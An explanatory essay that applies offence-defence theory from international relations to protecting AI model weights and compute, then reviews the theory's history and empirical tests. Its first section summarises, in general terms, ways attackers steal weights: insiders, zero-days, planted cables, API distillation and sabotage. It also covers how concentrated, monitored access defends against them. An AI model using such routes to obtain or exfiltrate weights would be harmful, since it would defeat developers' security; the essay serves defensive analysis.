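# Offence-defence balance and the protection of AI compute and model weights

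## What is being protected, and what does it mean for defence to have the advantage?

Offence-defence theory is a branch of international relations concerned with how much an attacker must spend to overcome what a defender has spent. Its most general prediction, according to *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001), is that war becomes more likely when offence has the advantage and peace more likely when defence has it. The political scientist Robert Jervis laid much of the groundwork in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Early writers applied the theory to armies and territory, and later ones extended it to cyberattacks. It applies just as well to the model weights that developers of advanced artificial intelligence now have to guard, and to the computing power, or compute, that trains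 and runs those models.

### Weights and compute

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training repeatedly adjusts using examples. Once training ends, they largely determine what the model produces in response to a given input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes each weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of a neural network. Stored as a file, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner still has the original afterwards, so they may not notice a theft.

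The file is valuable because it costs far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since overtaken by newer models. Reproducing such weights from scratch also requires chips, data and the technical improvements. A thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model of that generation at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

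An owner cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and there is then no point in guarding particular copies of these open-weight models.

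Compute, by contrast, consists of chips and the data centres that house them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the clusters behind the most advanced systems at hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can count them and nobody can duplicate them by copying a file. Once they are in racks and wired to power and cooling, moving them takes labour and time. An intruder who wants a rival's cluster will therefore rarely try to remove it, because using it in place or disabling it is far more practical.

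Developers have other secrets too, above all their algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are held in code, documents and people's heads, and RAND judged in a later report that this wide spread makes them harder to protect than weights, though not hopelessly so. An engineer can leave with an idea in their head, but nobody can memorise two terabytes of numbers, which is why IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible". Weights are therefore something of a best case for the defender, and a company that guarded them perfectly could still lose much of the knowledge that went into making them.

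### Ways in

An access point is any digital, physical or human route to weights or compute. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in or take something out.

A server program that handles the weights is a digital access point. It may contain a zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The USB socket on an engineer's workstation is a physical access point. RAND mentions a $180 cable that gives whoever planted it full remote control of the connected device. An employee with permission to read the weights is a human access point, because an attacker can bribe or blackmail that person, or get an accomplice hired into the same job.

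RAND catalogued 38 methods of obtaining model weights, in nine categories, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. Strong protection against one category does little against the others, so a company can spend heavily on software security and still lose its weights through bribery. Attackers can also exploit mundane oversights, such as a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less secure machine or an old login system that nobody switched off.

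Some access points exist on purpose. Commercial models normally have to be available online around the clock through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to the model and receive its answers. A company cannot close the API and stay in business, so it can only control what passes through it.

### Theft, unauthorised use and sabotage

An attacker may want to steal the weights, to use the weights or chips without permission, or to destroy or disable them. Most writing on the subject concentrates on theft. RAND covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and excludes misuse of legitimate APIs and attacks on a model's integrity or availability. IAPS also covers sabotage, particularly of AI systems on which armed forces, industry or critical infrastructure depend. The distinction between the three aims matters because a measure that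 makes one much harder to achieve may do nothing about another.

To steal model weights, a thief has to get in, find the file and move terabytes out without anyone noticing. The last step favours the defender, who can limit and monitor the volume of outgoing data. But the defender has to succeed every time, because the loss is permanent once a thief has a complete copy.

An attacker who only wants to use the model doesn't need to move the weights. Their requests and the model's answers are similar in volume to an ordinary customer's traffic, so a limit designed to stop a multi-terabyte transfer would hardly affect them. The defender still holds the weights and the chips, and can largely stop the harm by cutting off access once it spots the intruder. Distillation, however, blurs the line between use and theft. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of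 the other's abilities, and an attacker can do this through the API alone. RAND lists it among the methods of stealing weights, although the attacker never copies the weights file.

The large size of the weights makes them harder to steal, but it doesn't hinder a saboteur, who can corrupt the file or wreck the cooling without taking any data out. An owner can restore deleted weights from a backup at trivial cost, but has to buy and install new chips if a data centre burns out. Every backup is also another copy that could be stolen, so protecting against sabotage can make theft easier.

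### The balance as a ratio of costs

"Advantage" is a vague term, so theorists usually define it by comparing what the two sides must spend. Lynn-Jones, who edited the journal *International Security*, gives the example of castles. Before cannon, an attacker had to starve a castle out or send infantry across the moat and up the walls. Cannon made it cheaper to take a castle, which moved the balance towards offence even though the walls had not changed.

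He had given a numerical example of this in a 1995 article, which is quoted in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). If a state must spend $3 million on military capabilities to mount a successful offensive against a state that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. This ratio puts the attacker's spending first, so a higher number means a stronger defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the ratio, so a higher number means an easier attack and the same example gives one third.

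The example makes two simplifications that matter for AI. First, it assumes the ratio is fixed, so that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, $6 million just offsets $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason why this should hold in general. They study how the ratio changes as spending grows, using contest success functions, which are formulas for the attacker's expected success given what each side invests. Second, the example treats success as all or nothing. This is roughly right for the theft of weights, since the attacker either gets a working copy or doesn't. But sabotage can range from an hour's outage to a ruined site, so a cost ratio for sabotage means little unless we specify how much damage counts as success.

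No single number describes the offence-defence balance for AI, or for anything else. Garfinkel and Dafoe define each balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The actors may be a particular pair, such as England and France, or a typical pair within a larger system, such as nineteenth-century Europe. In 2001, Lynn-Jones similarly urged scholars to stop searching for one definition and accept that several balances coexist. A company that can defend its weights against a criminal gang attacking over the internet may be unable to defend them against a foreign intelligence service. RAND built its scale of security levels around this difference between attackers. Eight of its 38 attack methods are probably beyond amateurs, criminals and other attackers in its lower three categories, but within reach of better-resourced ones.

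Nobody has calculated the ratio in dollars for any of these contests. The closest available figures are RAND's scores, from 1 to 5, for how feasible each attack method is. These are rounded from the opinions of experts, who agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about spies, break-ins and the most capable states. Even the defender's total is hard to calculate. Spending on guards and software is easy to add up, but research also slows when fewer people can access the weights, and that loss is not billed to anyone.

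### What "defence-dominant" means

A contest is defence-dominant when an attacker must spend much more than the defender to expect success. How much more is a matter of judgement. The defender may still be vulnerable and need not have more money than the attacker.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on protecting its weights and the balance is 3:1, so that an attacker needs $300 million to steal them. That would stop nearly every criminal group, but not necessarily a state. RAND cites a budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations at the US Department of Defense in 2020, and a state with a similar budget could pay for the attack with about a twelfth of one year's funds. The company could therefore lose its weights even though defending them costs less than stealing them. RAND also lists organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including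 US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, but these breaches alone don't show whether attack or defence was cheaper.

If the balance were reversed, so that an attacker needed to spend only half as much as the defender, the same company with the same $100 million would still be safe from a gang that can raise $5 million, but only because the company is richer. It would lose that protection if the gang found a wealthy sponsor or the company had to cut its spending. Protection is sturdier when defence has the advantage, because the defender can match each increase in the attacker's budget with a smaller increase of its own.

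How much an attacker would spend to steal a model depends partly on whether it could train a comparable one itself. A state with the chips, data and engineers to do so has little reason to spend more on theft than training would cost, which IAPS puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for frontier models. Defence can therefore deter such a state without being perfect, as long as it makes theft more expensive than training. A state without those resources does not have this limit on its spending and may be more determined to steal.

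### The proposal

The proposal examined here aims to make attack harder than defence by limiting the ways in to a few and monitoring those closely. RAND's report includes the core of this idea in its urgent recommendations, which advise developers to move all copies of their weights onto a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model.

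If a defender spreads $1 million evenly across a hundred equally promising ways in, each gets $10,000 of protection, and the attacker has to beat only one. If the defender closes ninety of them, the same budget buys $100,000 of protection for each of the remaining ten. Provided the cost of beating a given amount of protection stays the same, the attacker must now spend ten times as much. Monitoring should add to the effect, because two terabytes are harder to hide in the traffic of ten closely watched channels than in that of a hundred that nobody has time to check.

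Real access points are harder to deal with than this calculation assumes. Closing them costs money and makes systems less convenient to use, they are never equally promising to an attacker, and the defender can only close the ones it knows about. RAND does not claim that its measures would make the contest defence-dominant. It judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the stronger measures needed might take about five years to develop and put in place. Its recommendations also cover only the theft of weights. Showing whether the same approach works for compute, or against unauthorised use, would require separate evidence. Gathering weights and chips at a handful of sites makes them easier to guard, but it may also make sabotage easier, because an attacker who wants to destroy them has fewer places to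 hit.

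## Why might an advantage for defence make conflict less likely?

The prediction that an advantage for defence makes war less likely is based on an explanation of how states that want peace can end up fighting.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each has to protect itself, and its preparations tend to frighten its neighbours. This is less of a problem for individuals, as Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, because someone who puts bars on their windows alarms only criminals.

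Britain before the First World War had no such harmless option. It needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey was right, but the British often overlooked that their navy could already seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade.

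Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they catch the stag and eat well, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that a companion is about to leave does better to leave too. A hunter who will starve without food that day may leave on the slightest suspicion.

How a state treats others therefore depends a great deal on how badly it would suffer if it trusted them wrongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, so it did not have to threaten others to protect itself. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so it had to protect itself in a way that threatened its neighbours, by claiming a right to interfere in their internal affairs.

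### What a dollar buys, and who should move first

Some steps a state takes to make itself safer frighten other states much more than other steps do. According to Jervis, the difference depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and on whether other states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

He approaches the advantage through two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. This is close to the cost ratio that Lynn-Jones later illustrated with numbers, and it bears mainly on arms races. If each side can restore its security by spending half as much as its rival has just added, and one state adds $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on until the increases become negligible, at a combined total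 of $200 million. If each side instead needs one and a half times what its rival has added, the responses rise to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing.

The second question is whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait for the other side to attack. The answer matters most in a crisis. If whoever strikes first can cripple the other side, a state that thinks war is coming has a reason to start it. Its rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to strike even sooner.

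Jervis treated money and timing as two aspects of one balance. In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as a ratio of costs, as Lynn-Jones had, and treated first-strike advantage as a separate concept.

Separating the two is useful because one can favour defence while the other favours attack. Nuclear weapons make it cheap for a state to keep the ability to retaliate, which Jervis considers equivalent to an advantage for defence. But Fearon (1997) notes in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that the same weapons would favour attack if a state kept them in bombers on exposed airfields, where an enemy could destroy the bombers before they took off.

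Offence can also have the advantage in cost without creating much pressure to strike first. Jervis imagines guerrillas who fight as well abroad as at home, each of whom takes ten defenders to destroy. Attacking would then cost less than defending. But a surprise raid would do little harm to fighters scattered through the hills, so there might be little need to move first.

Each problem also needs its own remedy. A state with exposed bombers can calm a crisis by moving them into shelters, even if conquest remains just as difficult overall.

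### Telling defence from offence

An advantage for defence eases the security dilemma but does not end it. Jervis argues that the dilemma nearly disappears when others can tell defensive forces and measures from offensive ones, a condition known as distinguishability. By his test, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns pass this test, but heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery do not. Most delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that such tanks and artillery were especially valuable to an attacker.

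If states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state that is content with its borders can buy only defences, such as forts, and its neighbours can see this. A state that plans a war has to buy offensive weapons, which usually takes long enough for others to respond. Governments that all want peace can also agree to ban offensive weapons.

Many people have doubted that weapons can be neatly divided into offensive and defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover the battlefield. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once German fortifications made it impossible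 for France to help them by invading Germany.

Jervis thinks one can often judge whether a weapon is more useful for attack or defence, though he accepts that many cases are unclear. A deeper doubt is whether states can signal their intentions in this way. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) explains that offensive realists, who expect states to seize power when they can, think such signalling will fail because aggressors have reasons to hide their plans.

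Nuclear weapons reverse the usual categories of offence and defence. Neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, so each relied on being able to retaliate. A system that shielded a country's cities therefore counted as offensive, because its owner could attack with less fear of retaliation. Missiles on submarines counted as defensive because, in the 1970s, they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were no use for finding the other side's submarines. Equipment for hunting submarines should have worried a rival more, because it threatened the rival's ability to retaliate.

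### Four worlds

Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defence from offence** | Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it. | The security dilemma exists, but states can often all be safe enough. Example: most of history, when mobile armies supplemented forts. |
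| **Others can tell defence from offence** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Hypothetical example: both superpowers rely on missile submarines, and submarines are easy to hunt. | Doubly stable. Example: Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons. |

In the doubly dangerous world, offence has the advantage and offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones, so a peaceful state buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reason to use them early. If defence gains the advantage while weapons remain hard to tell apart, a build-up still worries the neighbours, but they can respond slowly and at modest cost. If offence has the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, as when submarines are easy to hunt, a peaceful state can show restraint by not buying the means to hunt them, though it may find it hard to give up the chance to make its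 own cities safe. In the doubly stable world, defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, so peaceful states don't need offensive forces, and a state that acquires them reveals its aggressive aims.

The table sorts possibilities rather than reporting findings. One of its examples never happened, another assumes that leaders knew something they did not, and Jervis says that no case fits the doubly dangerous world completely. A real advantage for defence also does little for peace if nobody knows about it. Europe before the First World War appears in opposite corners of the table. Trenches and machine guns had given defence the advantage, but Europe's leaders believed that attack had it and acted on that belief.

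### How easy conquest leads to war

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that easy conquest makes war more likely in ten ways, and that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy has the same effects. He uses "offence dominant" loosely to mean that conquest is easier than usual, because conquest is almost never easier than defence.

An advantage for defence reduces conflict most directly by discouraging expansion. When offence has the advantage, attacks take fewer resources and succeed more often, which tempts even fairly moderate states to expand. Fear also drives expansion, because a state whose borders are hard to hold wants wider ones. Such a state fiercely resists even small gains by a rival, because the rival can use them to make larger gains.

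Preemption, or attacking because an enemy seems about to attack, is more tempting when offence has the advantage, because a successful first strike is more likely to change which side can conquer the other. Suppose a surprise attack could turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, neither side can conquer the other before or after the surprise attack. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, a state that would probably have been conquered can probably conquer its enemy by striking first.

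Slow changes in strength have a similar effect and open what Van Evera calls windows of opportunity and vulnerability. A declining state that expects its rival to be able to conquer it in ten years has a reason to fight now, while it can still win. When conquest is hard, the state can accept decline because it will still be able to defend itself.

When offence has the advantage, governments hide more about their forces and strategies, because a leaked war plan could lead to the state's destruction. Rivals then underestimate each other and enter wars they wrongly expect to win. Secrecy also makes surprise attacks easier to prepare and arms-control agreements harder to verify.

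When offence has the advantage, arms races speed up because a neighbour's forces are more threatening and the opening battles matter more. A state cannot rely on having time to mobilise, so it keeps a larger army in peacetime. As one side and then the other pulls ahead, the race creates new periods in which war looks attractive.

These mechanisms reinforce one another, but they are not independent arguments, because they all depend on conquest being easy or on leaders thinking that it is. The argument also depends on what counts as part of the balance. Van Evera includes alliances and other diplomatic arrangements as well as technology and geography. Fearon objects that if diplomacy designed to prevent war counts as an advantage for defence, it is close to a tautology to say that such an advantage prevents war.

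### When danger makes leaders cautious

Fearon defines the balance as the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and what it can expect from defending. A factor favours offence if it increases that difference. A state may have a high chance of winning because it has a larger army or mastered a new weapon before its rivals, but that does not mean the balance favours offence.

Fearon then points out that an offensive advantage makes the outcomes of war more extreme, an effect earlier writers had neglected. Wars tend to end in stalemate or small changes of territory when defence is strong, so a ruler can fight on the frontier with little fear of losing the throne. When offence is strong, an army is more likely to win or lose completely. A ruler willing to gamble one province against another might refuse to gamble his kingdom against his neighbour's at the same odds. An advantage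 for offence could therefore mean fewer wars, and Fearon thinks European history since 1648 tends to support this.

He also describes how a shift towards offence could lead to peace through diplomacy. If governments recognise that a new way of fighting makes invasion easier, they may be frightened into agreeing to punish any state that adopts it. The great powers may have done something like this after Napoleon showed what a mass army inspired by nationalism could do.

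Van Evera, replying to an earlier version of the paper, accepts that the reasoning about extreme outcomes seems sound but says there are very few historical examples of policymakers arguing for caution on these grounds. This objection is partly convincing, but leaders who never seriously considered a war would have had little reason to record why.

A more serious limit is that Fearon's argument is weaker for preemptive wars than for wars fought for gain. Fear of total defeat may restrain a ruler who is thinking of attacking a peaceful neighbour. But a ruler who believes the neighbour is about to attack risks total defeat either way, and may see striking first as the smaller risk.

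### When states choose how much to arm

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe use a formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* to challenge the usual view from another direction. In the model, two identical states each receive an income of 1 per period and decide how much to spend on arms, which are useful only in war, and whether to attack. In peace they split the disputed issues evenly and keep paying for arms. War continues until it eliminates one of them. The winner then pays the costs of the war, takes everything in dispute, benefits from ruling the loser's territory and no longer has anyone to arm against.

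The attacker's chance of winning comes from a contest success function:

P = mA / (mA + D)

Here A is the attacker's arms, D is the defender's arms and m is the offence-defence balance, with a higher m making attack easier. If both sides have equal arms, the attacker wins 25% of the time when m is one third, 50% when m is 1 and 75% when m is 3.

A made-up example shows how a state decides whether to attack when arms are fixed. Suppose that each state spends 0.2 per period on arms. The disputed issues are worth 0.2 per period, the loser's territory is worth 0.5, and the cost of war is 0.3. Each state values every future period at 90% of the one before. Permanent peace is then worth 9 to each state. A state that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 0.8, its income after paying for arms in that period, plus another 12.5 if the attack succeeds. Attacking is therefore better than permanent peace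 only if the chance of success exceeds about 66%.

- When m is one third, an attack succeeds only 25% of the time, so neither state attacks. A state that expects its neighbour to attack is happy to wait, because defenders usually win.
- When m is 1.5, an attack succeeds 60% of the time, which is not enough to tempt a state whose neighbour is peaceful. But if it expects the neighbour to attack, waiting gives it a 40% chance of winning, and attacking at the same moment gives it 50%. Peace and war are both stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. This is the stag hunt again.
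- When m is 3, an attack succeeds 75% of the time, and both states attack whatever they expect of each other.

When states can choose how much to arm, an advantage for offence has another cost. To keep the peace, each state must hold enough arms to make attacking it unattractive, and that amount rises as the advantage shifts towards offence. Money spent on arms can't be spent on consumption, so both states become poorer even without a war. If the shift goes far enough, they can't afford enough arms to deter an attack, and they fight. Up to this point, Bressler and colleagues agree with the older theory.

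They differ from it on what happens if offence keeps gaining after war has become inevitable. Extra arms raise a state's chance of victory most when offence and defence are evenly matched. For two states with equal arms, the formula implies that 1% more arms adds 0.25 percentage points to that chance when m is 1, 0.19 when m is 3 and only 0.09 when m is 9. As offence gains, victory depends more on who attacks and less on who has the larger army. States that put enough weight on the present therefore spend less on arms and keep more of their income.

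Wars also become shorter as offence gets stronger. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate and leads to another. They set the chance of stalemate at 1/(m + 1), where m is offence's advantage over defence. A war then takes 11 operations on average if defence has a tenfold advantage, 2 if the sides are evenly matched and 1.1 if offence has a tenfold advantage. Every operation costs the same, so shorter wars cost less. This result is less surprising than it looks, because it follows from the assumption that stronger offence makes stalemate less likely.

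The two states' combined welfare therefore falls as the balance shifts towards offence, then rises again. Welfare can be lower in the middle than at the offensive extreme because states in the middle either pay for large armies to keep the peace or, if peace fails, use them to fight a long war. At the offensive extreme, a quick war leaves one state with no rival and no further need for arms. The paper's examples include Japan, where new siege cannon and permanent armies helped three warlords unite the country after more than a century of civil war, and a long peace followed.

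States are still best off when defence has a strong advantage. A small army is then enough to deter an attack, so they spend little on arms and don't have to pay for a war. A war would also last longer than under any other offence-defence balance, which gives states another reason not to start one.

Several qualifications weaken the case for the offensive extreme. The benefits come after one state has destroyed the other, and the model leaves out the risk of a bad regime entrenching itself over the enlarged territory. Bressler and colleagues note that a voluntary union would bring the same savings without the war. They also warn that leaders have often overestimated offence. Germany in 1941, North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1980 each launched an invasion they expected to end quickly, but it turned into years of attrition. Such leaders think they are at the offensive end of the U and discover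 during the war that they are in the middle.

The upturn also disappears if war is costly enough. In the invented example, once the cost of war exceeds 0.73 per period, even certain victory is worse than peace, so neither state has a reason to attack a peaceful neighbour, however strong offence becomes. The authors call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created it for many countries.

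The model leaves out limited wars, so it may overstate how much a defensive advantage reduces conflict. Every war in it is a fight to the death, so states cannot fight over a province and then stop. Fearon expects limited wars when defence is strong and rulers feel safe in their capitals. If he is right, a strong defensive advantage could reduce wars of conquest while still allowing frequent fighting along borders.

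### What follows if the premises hold

If defence has a large advantage and leaders know it, a state can respond late to a rival's build-up and still spend less than the rival has. Small states can also hold out against larger ones, or at least make an attacker's losses too high for conquest to be worth trying. If striking first also brings no advantage, a government in a crisis can take the time to find out what the other side intends.

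If defence has the advantage and other states can see that a state's preparations are purely defensive, that state can become safer without making the others less safe. Other states can recognise a line of forts as defensive more easily than a well-guarded data centre, whose chips could be used for almost anything.

Even then, states would still have reasons to fight. Jervis expects security dilemmas to persist over interests beyond the homeland, and a state that wants its neighbour's land will keep looking for a way around the defences, as Germany did between the world wars. But wars between states that would both have preferred peace should become rarer.

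## Can the balance be measured, and does history bear the theory out?

To test whether a defensive advantage makes war rarer, researchers must measure the advantage without looking at whether war broke out. By the late 1990s, critics of offence-defence theory were complaining that scholars had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it.

### Putting a number on the balance

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) was a reply to both complaints. It defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that under this definition, unlike Lynn-Jones's, the ratio can change with the defender's spending.

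Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides use their forces competently. Otherwise the ratio would partly measure the quality of the generals, and a badly led invasion would make defence look stronger than it was.

Several factors move the ratio. On the usual view of technology, which Blagden summarises, mobility helps attackers because they have to cross ground, and firepower helps defenders because they have to stop them. Mountains, seas and long distances make attacking harder. Larger armies tend to help the defender because they can cover a whole frontier. Nationalism tends to as well, because people fight hard for their own country and make it hard to occupy. Attackers benefit when gains are cumulative, meaning that they can use what they have conquered to conquer more. For example, Germany invaded France in 1940 partly with tanks it had taken from Czechoslovakia.

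Some theorists would measure the balance by technology alone. Blagden reports that they do so because technology is the one factor in every version of the theory, and because it affects all states, whereas a mountain range affects only the states beside it. They also worry that a balance with enough ingredients could explain any outcome after the fact. Their version is easier to test, but it leaves out things that plainly affect wars. By their measure, Belgium and Britain were equally protected against Germany in 1940, although only Britain had a sea in the way.

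Even with an agreed definition, the measured balance depends on what counts as success, including how likely the attacker must be to win. Under the contest success function that Bressler and colleagues use, an attacker who wins 25% of the time with the same arms as the defender needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, nine times for a 75% chance and 27 times for a 90% chance. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that success could be measured by the area captured, by its economic value or as a simple yes or no. Analysts can also measure each side's investment in dollars, military units or lost welfare. Dollars are easier to count, but lost welfare is often more relevant to a government's decision.

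Some critics consider the cost ratio impossible to measure and prefer a more concrete measure, such as an attacker's casualties per unit of territory taken. Historians can estimate this for battles that took place, but not for attacks that governments considered and abandoned. Those are the cases in which a strong defence kept the peace, so leaving them out removes much of the relevant evidence.

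Glaser and Kaufmann think the critics exaggerate how hard the balance is to measure. They have a point, because military planners routinely estimate the forces an operation would need. But each estimate covers one operation, and a theory about whole eras needs an estimate that holds for many states over decades.

### Do weapons favour one side?

The political scientist Keir Lieber has challenged the idea that mobility favours attack and firepower favours defence. His cases include railways, artillery and tanks.

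Railways made armies more mobile, which should have helped attackers. Prussia used them to gather its armies for wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. But an army that crosses a border leaves its own railways behind, and the defender can wreck the tracks ahead of it. In September 1914 France moved troops by rail to the fighting near Paris, while the German armies, advancing on foot, had moved too far ahead of many of their supplies.

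Artillery added firepower, which should have helped defenders. In the First World War it killed huge numbers of attacking infantry, but it was also the attackers' main means of destroying trenches. Tanks also helped both attackers and defenders, though they look like the clearest case of an offensive weapon. Germany used them to great effect against France in 1940, but France and Britain had at least as many tanks in that campaign. In 1943 the Soviet army used tanks in the defence that stopped the German offensive at Kursk.

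Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, argued in 2001 that how armies use their forces matters more than what weapons they have. The western front makes this plausible. In 1916 Britain and France attacked on the Somme for four and a half months and advanced about six miles at most. In March 1918 Germany attacked over some of the same ground and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks. New technology explains little of this, because Germany used few tanks and mostly familiar weapons. Its methods were better. Its troops followed a short, intense bombardment in small groups that slipped past strongpoints instead of advancing in lines. Germany had also brought divisions from the Russian front, and part of the British line was thinly held.

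Glaser and Kaufmann could answer that their ratio describes what competent armies would achieve, and that the armies of 1916 had not yet learned how to attack trenches. That answer makes the definition coherent but less useful for prediction, because a government that wants to know whether an attack will succeed also has to judge how well both armies will fight.

### The First World War as a test

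By 1914, machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing artillery had made it very deadly to attack prepared positions. The main continental powers nevertheless planned to begin a war by attacking, and under its 1913 regulations the French army recognised no law but the offensive. Political scientists call this faith in attack the cult of the offensive. About 27,000 French soldiers were killed on 22 August 1914 alone. By the end of the year, the armies in the west were in trenches, and the front moved little until 1918.

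If the actual balance determines whether states fight, the outbreak of war in 1914, when defence had the advantage, counts against the theory. Its defenders reply that governments act on what they believe, which is why Van Evera argues that a mistaken belief in easy conquest has the same effects as conquest actually being easy. Germany's war plan, for example, relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so when Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German commanders saw every day of waiting as a danger.

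It is reasonable to include leaders' perceptions in the theory, but doing so can make it impossible to refute. If a state attacks when defence is strong, a supporter of the theory can say that the state's leaders must have thought attack was easy. If the only evidence for this is that they attacked, no war could count against the theory. Researchers can test the theory only if they have other evidence of what leaders believed, such as their plans and letters from before the crisis.

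Such evidence is plentiful for 1914, but scholars disagree about what it means. An offensive plan does not prove that its planners thought attack was easy. Russia had promised France that it would attack Germany early, so that Germany could not concentrate on defeating France. When Russia invaded East Prussia in August, Germany moved two army corps away from the western front. Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that such commitments to allies gave states good reasons to plan offensives, even when defence was strong.

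German leaders may also have been less confident of a short war than the usual account suggests. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1906, had warned the Kaiser that the next war would be long and exhausting. Lieber argued in a 2007 article that German leaders went to war knowing it could be long. If he is right, the cult of the offensive explains much less about the most important decision, Germany's choice to go to war.

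The crisis also mixed two things that Glaser and Kaufmann keep apart. The fear of losing time after Russia mobilised concerned the advantage of moving first, while the trenches showed how hard it was to conquer territory. A government could have been right that delay was dangerous but wrong that attacking would be easy. The war is therefore better evidence that pressure to act quickly is dangerous than that easy conquest leads to war.

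Fearon raises the more basic problem that the First World War was both a source of the theory and its main test. Scholars built the theory partly to explain that war, so its fit with the war is not much independent support. They need to test it on cases that did not help shape it.

### Counting wars

Van Evera studied Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and concluded that war is far more likely when conquest is easy or leaders think it is. His comparison covers a wide range of conditions, but he had to judge when conquest was easy and what leaders believed. Someone who supports the theory and knows when the wars happened may, even in good faith, make those judgements in its favour.

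Statistical tests can reduce this problem by fixing the coding rules in advance. In *Attack and Conquer?*, Adams (2003) studied great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She used technology to determine whether offence, defence or deterrence was dominant, then examined how well that explained attacks and conquests. Deterrence is a separate category because a state with nuclear weapons may be unable to stop an attack but able to retaliate with devastating force. She found that her technological measure significantly predicted both attack and conquest, and she published her codebook and data so that others could check the coding.

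Adams's finding supports the theory, but it covers only the strongest states, which can most easily attack one another. The pattern is statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be chance, but this does not show that technology was the largest influence. The period after 1945 brought nuclear weapons, a rivalry between two superpowers and new alliances all at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

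Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, reached a much less favourable result. They used time-series models to test whether the number of wars and militarised disputes across the international system changed as the balance shifted. Militarised disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They also compared the balance with other explanations of conflict, because some supporters had called it the "master key" to war and peace. Their results cast doubt on the theory, and they found that rival theories had important explanatory power.

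The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because Adams studied attack and conquest by powerful states, while Gortzak and colleagues studied conflict across the whole system, including disputes in which no one may have been attempting conquest. A single balance for the whole system also hides differences between pairs of states. If attack is easy against one neighbour and hopeless against another, the average may predict little even if governments respond closely to each balance. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the balance explains conflict in general, but weaker evidence against the claim that it affects particular decisions to attack.

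Win rates are a different kind of evidence. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991 won 55% of them. Their win rate was 43% in the 47 wars after 1900 and only 33% in the 23 wars after 1945. These figures imply a win rate of over 70% before 1900.

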